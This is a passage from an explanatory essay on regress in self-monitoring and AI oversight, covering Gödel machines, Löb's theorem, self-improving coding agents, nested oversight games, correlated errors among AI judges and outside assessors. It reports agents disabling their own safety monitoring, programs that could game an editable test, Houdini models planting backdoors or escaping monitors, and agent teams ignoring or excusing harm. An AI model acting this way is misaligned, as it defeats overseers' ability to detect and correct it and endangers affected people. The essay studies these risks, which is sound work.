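The example assumes that a look reveals the route's true quality. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that this is often impossible, because quality usually means closeness to the best possible answer, which the program doesn't have. A 260-kilometre route is excellent if the shortest is 250 kilometres and poor if the shortest is 100. The program then has to estimate the quality, and a bad estimate leads it to the wrong entry in the policy.

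### The regress in decision theory

Economists ran into the same regress when they tried to model people who can't work out the best choice. One approach is to assume that people choose the best method of deciding, given how much effort each method takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, starts from the objection that if choosing the best action is too hard for people, choosing the best method may be too hard as well.

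In Lipman's example, a person can take either $100 or an amount that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The person can see the number, so they have all the information they need, but they haven't worked out whether it is prime. They could try to calculate the answer, or first buy a book of methods for calculating it. Each option brings new uncertainty about how well it would work, and new ways to reduce that uncertainty.

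Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes the regress as the sequence *P*, *F*(*P*), *F*²(*P*), and so on, where *P* is the original problem and each application of *F* adds the cost of solving the previous problem. He sees no reason to expect such sequences to converge often.

Lipman proves that a related sequence does converge. It eventually reaches a set of options that already includes every available way to reduce the person's uncertainty about those options, so another level would add nothing. The finite levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are generally not enough, because at each level a person can ask questions only about the levels below. A procedure that makes one calculation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on, belongs to none of these levels, so it is a new option after all of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence with transfinite numbers, which extend counting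 beyond the finite numbers.

His proof needs few assumptions. Adding options must not change how the person views the existing ones, and there must be some limit, possibly infinite, on how much information one calculation can use. The ordinary endless sequence is enough under stricter limits, where each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on a limited number of levels, and there is a maximum number of steps. A real computer with finite memory and a deadline would probably meet these conditions.

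The theorem still gives a designer little practical guidance. Lipman calls it "nonconstructive" because it proves that a complete set of options exists without showing how to find it. It also takes the person's perceptions as given, and Lipman grants that these may be badly wrong, so a program that greatly overestimated its own reliability could fit the model. He adds that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so even a complete set of options does not amount to full self-oversight.

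In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that the higher-level problems look less and less like those that people with limited abilities face. The effort needed to solve them rises quickly with each level, while the benefit soon shrinks. He also describes a different type of result, from Philippe Mongin, that identifies a level above which all further rational deliberation leads to the same action. Such a result would be more useful to a designer because it would justify stopping at that level, but someone would have to prove it for the system in question.

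Conlisk's practical advice is to keep *P* and *F*(*P*) and ignore the rest, which amounts to one object level and one meta-level. He admits that this is hard to defend in theory. Someone who can't solve *P* has no obvious way to solve *F*(*P*), which is often more complicated. People might learn the right amount of effort by facing similar problems repeatedly, but only under delicate conditions. Otherwise, he writes, stopping at *F*(*P*) may be just "a compromise of expedience".

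### What the stopping rule takes for granted

Cost can be a good reason to stop adding monitors. Suppose, ignoring false alarms, that a system makes a wrong decision 10% of the time and each error costs $100. A monitor that catches 90% of these errors saves an average of $9 per decision. If it costs $2 per decision to run, the net saving is $7. A second monitor that costs the same and catches 90% of the errors the first one misses would save only 90 cents per decision, for a net loss of $1.10, so the designer should stop at one.

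This calculation assumes that the first monitor works. If the first monitor had broken and caught nothing, the second would be worth $7 per decision. The argument for leaving the first monitor unchecked therefore depends on its working, which is what a check would test.

Hansen and Zilberstein's policy depends on its performance profile in the same way. Suppose a look costs the courier's program 50 cents, and a software update breaks the search so that it never improves a route. The program looks after one minute and again after two, finds a rough route both times, and under the policy it continues each time. It ends up with $10 − $6 − $1 = $3, but acting at once would have earned $10. If the profile were still correct, the chance of ten such deliveries in a row would be about one in a million. But the policy uses each look only to choose the next action, and nothing compares the results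 with the profile.

The program could update the profile from its own search results, but only if it keeps searching. Suppose the profile mistakenly records the 50% chance of improvement as 5%. Another minute of searching then appears to gain 50 cents at a cost of $2, so the program uses the rough route immediately, which looks to an observer like a sensible decision to save time. It gives up an average of $4.50 per delivery and never runs the search that would reveal the error.

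A designer could guard against this by making the program search for a minute and check the result on one delivery in 50, whatever the profile implies. Even if the 5% figure were right, this would cost only about 4 cents per delivery. If the true figure were 50%, 20 such trials would produce about ten good routes, where the 5% figure implies one. Nothing would monitor the component that ran these trials.

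## The Gödel machine: a program that may rewrite its own checker

The stopping rules all relied on software that nothing checked, such as the performance profile or the component that runs trial searches. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program with no unchecked software. It can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that checks rewrites, once it has proved that the change is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems also limit what the machine can prove about itself.

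### The parts of the machine

The starting software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot towards petrol depots. A proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs about the machine. The aim is to maximise utility, which is usually the expected sum of all rewards *r* from the present time *t* to the end of the machine's life, *T*:

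*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Proofs start from axioms, which the designer has to supply. They cover:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the rewards, and the cost of each instruction and action;
- the environment, as far as the designer can describe it;
- ordinary mathematics and probability theory;
- the complete text of the starting software;
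- the utility function.

Only six instructions can change a proof. They add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a theorem to free memory, store a candidate rewrite, check whether the proof is finished, and turn a reading of the machine's current memory into a theorem. Because nothing else can write to a proof, an invalid step can't get in, and the machine doesn't need a separate proof verifier.

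The sixth instruction cannot reliably read memory that changes during the reading. The instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, changes with every instruction, including those that read it. Schmidhuber's design does not turn such readings into theorems. Instead, the machine can sometimes work out the value from its own code or read a copy that the hardware saves at intervals.

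### One rewrite, step by step

Schmidhuber's example of an easy improvement is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Suppose the machine has 10 million steps left and divides them equally between its proof searcher and its problem solver, which earns 1 point per 1,000 steps. A candidate rewrite would do the same proof search in half the steps and give the other 2.5 million to the problem solver, which would earn 2,500 more points. Installing the rewrite would take 10,000 steps and lose at most 10 points.

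1. The proof searcher stores the candidate in a reserved area of memory.
2. It adds axioms about the hardware, the current code and the rewards to the proof.
3. It applies rules of inference until it has shown that the new routine gives the same results as the old one in half the steps.
4. It derives the target theorem, which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time *t*₁ has a higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
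5. The checking instruction confirms that the last line has the form of a target theorem and that *t*₁ is still far enough ahead. It then sets a "switch" bit to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed, and hands control to the candidate.
6. The candidate overwrites the old routine. It could equally overwrite the checking instruction, if the proof covered that change.

The option of leaving the software as it is includes everything the old software might find later. The machine therefore won't install a small improvement if waiting for a better one has a higher expected utility. The comparison also includes every later rewrite that the present one makes possible. Schmidhuber concludes that all the meta-levels are "collapsed into one", so a meta-meta-level would add nothing.

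The Gödel machine breaks the regress argument's ban on loops, because its proof searcher examines changes to itself. Over time, the loop becomes a chain in which each version of the software approves the next. The first version has no predecessor, so only its designer can approve it.

### What the proofs take for granted

A Gödel machine can prove false claims if its axioms are wrong. Suppose multiplication takes one step according to the hardware axioms but three on the actual chip. The machine could then prove that a routine full of multiplications is faster than the old one, and install it even though it is slower.

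The problem would be worse if the machine read its clock and turned the reading into a theorem that contradicted the axiom. Unlike active logic, the Gödel machine has no rule for withdrawing contradictory statements, so it could then prove the target theorem for any candidate, even one that erased the machine's memory. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem explicitly assumes that the axioms are consistent. He suggests that a realistic version would treat its hardware as unreliable and prove only statements about probabilities, which a single surprising reading would not contradict.

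The utility function is equally basic. The machine can replace it, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the present one. This rules out a rewrite that simply makes the function return huge rewards. It also means that a designer's mistake in the function would probably survive every rewrite, since a corrected function would usually score worse under the mistaken one.

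### Full self-description is possible

The description that 3-Lisp, the language with the endless tower of interpreters, has of itself leaves out errors and storage. A Gödel machine needs the whole text of its starting software among its axioms, and the axioms are part of that software. This looks like a box that has to contain itself, but a short instruction shows how to do it:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

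Anyone who carries this out prints the instruction itself, complete. The trick is to use one piece of text both as a command and as data, so the text needs no copy of a copy. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, known as the recursion theorem. For every computable procedure *F* that takes a program's text and an input *x*, there is a program *e* such that

*e*(*x*) = *F*(*e*, *x*).

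So for any computation that can be performed on a program's text, there is a program that performs it on its own text. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theorem as a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions.

The same theorem limits monitors. Suppose a monitor could always predict from a program's text whether the program will print "error". By Kleene's theorem, some program gives its own text to this monitor and then does the opposite of the prediction. The monitor is wrong about that program, so no such monitor exists. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, so no monitor can be adequate for all possible programs. Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events, which makes these infinite classes of programs largely irrelevant to it. That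 seems right, since a designer needs a monitor for only one system.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Three theorems prevent a program from proving that its own reasoning is sound, even if it contains its own description. They apply to any consistent theory, *T*, that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list. All three rest on the diagonal lemma, which Perlis explains in his discussion of "loopy" self-reference. According to the lemma, for any property that *T* can express, there is a sentence that *T* proves equivalent to "this sentence lacks the property".

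Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that *T* cannot define "true" for its own sentences. If it could, the lemma would supply a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not, a contradiction.

Gödel's theorems use provability, which *T* can express, in place of truth. The lemma then gives a sentence *g* equivalent to "*T* does not prove *g*". If *T* proved *g*, it would also prove "*T* does not prove *g*", so a consistent *T* does not prove *g*. This argument can be carried out in *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* is consistent, then *g*". A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove *g*. This is Gödel's second theorem.

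Martin Löb's theorem asks when *T* can prove "if *T* proves *s*, then *s* is true" for a sentence *s*. The answer is only when *T* already proves *s*. It follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *s*, then *s*".
2. Let *U* be *T* with "not *s*" as an extra axiom. *U* proves that *T* does not prove *s*.
3. If *T* does not prove *s*, then adding "not *s*" to *T* causes no contradiction. So *U* proves its own consistency.
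4. By Gödel's second theorem, *U* is inconsistent. "Not *s*" therefore contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves *s*.

If *T* could prove "whatever *T* proves is true" for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

### Why an equally strong successor is hard to approve

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying programs in 2013. They were working on how a program reasons about its own future versions when these may be far more intelligent, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls Vingean reflection. The present version can't list everything a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to approve the successor's way of deciding instead.

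Suppose machine M1 takes an action only if theory *T* proves it is safe. M1 is considering building M2, which would use the same theory and rule.

1. M2 will take an action *b* only if *T* proves "*b* is safe".
2. M1 can prove this by reading M2's code.
3. To conclude that *b* is safe, M1 also needs "if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only if it already proves that *b* is safe.
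5. M1 would therefore have to prove the safety of each of M2's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building M2.

M1 could approve a successor with a weaker theory. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom "whatever *T*₀ proves is true", let *T*₂ add the same statement about *T*₁, and so on. A machine that uses *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, but after ten generations the sequence of successors reaches *T*₀ and has to stop.

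This also affects some of the Gödel machine's rewrites. In the speed-up above, the proof only has to show that the faster search gives the same results as the old one, whether or not those results are true. If the machine used the saved steps to look for more rewrites, the value of the change would depend on whether those future rewrites were good. The machine would then have to rely on its own future proofs, which Löb's theorem obstructs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this "Löbian obstacle" as a bar to fully certifying a successor.

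### Partial ways round Löb's theorem

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor agent think but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. That brings back an uneditable part, which the Gödel machine was meant to do without. The paper also discusses two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and deductive power never falls below a set level.

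Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem requires self-referential sentences and three assumptions about knowledge: an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it has this knowledge, and knows whatever the logic proves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent under these conditions, and offers two that avoid the obstacle.

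Probabilistic reasoning may be the most promising way to avoid this obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next.

The most developed result concerns logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates for longer. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that it trusts its own later beliefs in the following sense:

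E[*φ* × *A*] ≳ *p* × E[*A*]

E is the inductor's present expectation, and *φ* counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. *A* is 1 if the inductor's later probability for *φ* is clearly above *p*, 0 if it is not above *p*, and between 0 and 1 in a narrow band just above *p*. Dividing both sides by E[*A*] shows that if the inductor's later probability for a conjecture is assumed to be above 90%, its present probability under that assumption is already about 90% or more.

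The band prevents a paradox that arises with sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". This sentence is false whenever the later probability is 50% or more, so an inductor with exact access to its later probability would be right not to trust that probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the solution as giving the present beliefs only "limited-precision access" to the later ones.

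The guarantee is weaker than a proof of soundness. The symbol ≳ allows an error that shrinks towards zero as the inductor runs, but does not specify its size on any given day. The theorem covers only an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, not in a different program it might build.

### What the theorems leave possible

A program can still monitor itself in useful ways. *T* cannot prove that all its proofs are sound, but it can check any one proof line by line. A program can compare its predictions with results, time its own routines, or detect that two of its beliefs conflict. Carter and Schneider's parity checker reveals its own stuck wires, and engineers can prove this because the list of faults is finite.

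A stronger theory can also prove that *T* is consistent, as set theory does for arithmetic. This resembles monitoring from outside, and the stronger theory's consistency then needs support from elsewhere.

Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including "this theory is consistent". A user who doubted the theory would have no more reason to believe that sentence than anything else the theory proves. Löb's theorem makes it harder for a program to approve its successors, but much of what it rules out would have been poor evidence anyway.

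Proof can also serve a smaller purpose than the one Schmidhuber gave it. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to prove that each modification preserves chosen properties of the system. She thinks progress in program verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. Proving that a change never deletes the log is probably much easier than proving that it raises expected utility for the rest of the machine's life.

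### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber remarks that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, humans can't do much either. But programmers routinely adopt unproved changes after testing them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a self-rewriting program on that basis in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

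The program begins as a simple coding agent, which is a language model with a command line and a file editor. It then repeats a cycle 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chances, and having many working offspring lowers them.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
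3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the programming test SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, Polyglot. The program's changes to itself included a more precise file editor and a step that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. The gain carried over when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one. Because these models are now old, the improvement matters more than the scores.

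Keeping the weaker agents helped. The best SWE-bench agent is descended from two agents that scored below their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both. The program did worse when it kept only its latest agent, and also when the original agent made all the changes.

Tests are less exact than proofs. If an agent solves half of all tasks, its score on a sample of 60 will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Choosing the best of many agents also favours those that scored well by luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full set.

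A good score also has to indicate that an agent can produce good offspring. This is plausible as long as both the tasks and the self-modification consist of programming. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses the mismatch between an agent's score and this ability by judging agents partly on the performance of their descendants.

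### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a prompt written by people tells a model how to read the logs and propose the next improvement, and the agents can't edit this step. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) finds that self-improving agents in general rely mostly on loops that people designed and fixed.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that adding a second program to improve the improver would only move this limit up a level and lead to "an infinite regress of meta-levels". They instead combine the part that does tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program that can edit both. The improving part starts with little more than the instruction to modify any part of the code.

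They ran it on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks held back from the search.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with its fixed prompt rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
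| Hyperagents with the improving part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 in paper review overstates the progress, because the starting agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format. The program's lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant, but the program did about as well as people had done by adapting the prompt.

A transfer experiment shows more clearly that the improving part itself got better. Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and allowed 50 rounds of changes. The score rose by 0.620 with only the evolved improving part, by 0.100 with only the evolved task-solving part, and not at all without either.

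Some of the program's additions to itself were for self-monitoring, including a tracker for its scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one case it detected that it was accepting 99% of the papers, with an accuracy of 49%, and made a correction that raised its accuracy to 63%. At another point the memory recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far and made the program too lenient. No theorem rules out such checks, though they depended on data from outside the program. It could count its own acceptances, but it needed the record of real decisions to find that its accuracy was no better than chance.

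### The test that stays outside

Making the improver editable leaves other parts fixed.

| System | What decides whether a change is good | What nothing inside the system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | A proof that it raises expected utility | The starting axioms and utility function, and the match between the axioms and the hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on programming tasks | The tasks and scoring, the language model, the choice of parents, the prompt for proposing improvements |
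| Hyperagents | Scores on the chosen tasks | The tasks and scoring, the language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

In a side experiment, hyperagents could also edit the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, they reached an average score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. The differences were not statistically significant.

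The programs could never edit the evaluation. If a program's survival depends on a test that it can rewrite, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to change the test so that it gives one. A Gödel machine avoids this because it judges any new utility function by the old one. A system that relies on testing could also judge a new test by the old one, but only if it could not change the old test.

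A fixed test can still mislead, and both papers warn that agents may find ways to raise their scores without getting better at what the test was meant to measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that true performance can decline when a stand-in measure differs from the real objective, even if the program never changes its goals. In the paper-review task, the score measures agreement with past decisions, not the quality of the review. If past reviewers were unfair to some kind of paper, a hyperagent would score better by learning to be unfair in the same way.

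The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests keeping later versions faithful to safety rules by adding a part that the program cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This part would be a fixed top layer, like the one in SALS, and its designers would have to check it themselves.

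## AI models overseen by other AI models

A final part that designers check themselves is useful only if they understand what the rest of the system does. Language models now produce more text and code than people can read, so companies use other models to check it. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), models grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply the reward signals that train other models, and monitor models in use. They do this work because they are cheaper and more plentiful than human reviewers.

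The regress appears as soon as a company uses one AI model to oversee another. If it doesn't trust a model to write code unchecked, it has no obvious reason to trust a similar model to do the checking. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

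### Nested oversight

Nested oversight is a plan for getting from models that people can check to models that they can't.

1. People test a weak model until they trust it.
2. The trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one.
3. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on.

In SALS, the top layer is the component with no monitor inside the system. Here it is the weakest model, which makes sense because people can test that model most thoroughly. The drawback is that every monitor is less capable than the model it watches.

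Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this drawback in four games between a Guard, which tries to detect or prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models of different strengths played both roles, and each model received a rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is *d* points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

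*p* = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A Guard that is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often nested oversight would succeed if the final model scored 400 points higher in general ability than the first trusted model.

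| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one Mafia member by discussion and voting | Both sides, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guards only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden flaw that another model has planted in a program | Mainly Houdinis | 10.0% |
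| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping, in a story told by a third model | Mainly Guards | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate of the four, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis were more likely to plant a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw from the Guard.

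### The best number of steps

Oversight succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. Suppose also that the final model is 800 points more capable than the first trusted one.

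| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, and in this example four steps are best. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best, because dividing the gap would only add risky games. Engels and colleagues prove that in games that strongly favour the Guard, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap. But in Backdoor Code, two steps are best for moderate gaps and one is best for large gaps.

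A company would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each round had a 1% chance of a permanent failure, the chance of avoiding one would fall to half after 69 rounds. If each round had a 10% chance, this would take about seven rounds.

These estimates assume that a model that loses to its Guard can be trusted as the Guard for the next step, but losing a game of Mafia doesn't make a model trustworthy. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results, and they acknowledge that errors in a real chain might compound. For example, if the first Guard missed a backdoor in the second model, that model would still have the backdoor when it became a Guard. The games are also simple, and the Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for current systems, but they show how quickly oversight can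 become unreliable when fairly good monitors are chained together.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A monitor can also miss a fault because it would have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found this in programs that students had written separately, and language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies.

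Measuring this similarity takes some care, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on about 813, because both would be right on 810 and both would give the same wrong answer on about 3. If the two models actually agree on 907, *κ* is about 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that *κ* rises with accuracy, even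 between models from different developers.

AI judges also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge received higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

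Kim and colleagues describe what happens when a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. It accepts a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. It also rejects a right answer to any question it gets wrong, so it underrates stronger models. The second error matters more for nested oversight, where the model under review is always the stronger one.

A weak model can teach a stronger one if their errors differ. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weak models' answers, the strong models improved most where the two models' errors were least similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy. If capable models continue to grow more alike, they will learn less from each other and catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

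### More judges and more model families

Adding judges helps much less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, *φ*, into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

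effective judges = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges (*k* = 9) with an error correlation of *φ* = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

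Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the same pattern appears in a test with more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that model's answer.

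Choosing models from different companies seems the obvious remedy, yet the three most similar pairs on Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues explain why this kind of variety may achieve little. If two monitors accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

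Suppose two monitors each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ* = 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, but halving each monitor's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1 when they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way. A more accurate monitor is therefore usually a better choice than one from a different company.

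Checking monitors for contradictions can reveal some of their shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues present each model separately with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, they also both accept the true statement, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, they accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks the same as agreeing on the truth. Designers would prefer to use more consistent models, but these contradict themselves less, so the check works less well on them.

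### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Agents can also fail to act on a fault they are able to detect. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

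These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so even a perfect choice of those 27 would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to sacrifice one goal, and teams tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But when the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in one kind of team, therefore doesn't predict how it will behave in another kind of team.

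Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three setups with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of the setups reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The teams monitored every coder's work, but not adequately.

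Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. An independent ethics lead also helped in a further set of tasks that involved writing consulting proposals.

The lead ran on the same model as the other coders, so appointing it added no new ability to recognise a fault. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They compare it to research on bystanders in emergencies and on the organisational failures behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program or found harm. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore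 it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the news results less well.

This evidence has its own monitoring problem, because another Claude model read the agents' records and classified their behaviour. Srinivasan and colleagues required this model to support each finding with a quotation, which guards against invented behaviour but not overlooked behaviour. They also studied only Claude models. Even if the result holds more widely, a safety lead doesn't end the regress, because nothing in the arrangement requires anyone to check the lead. The other agents may even check less once the lead is officially responsible for safety.

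### Outside assessors

Someone at the company is responsible for the AI monitors, and since late 2026 outside assessors have begun to check the company too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would receive access similar to an employee's and publish its results. Anthropic also says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

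METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk and point out where redactions mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but it means that outside readers can't retrace much of METR's reasoning. Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

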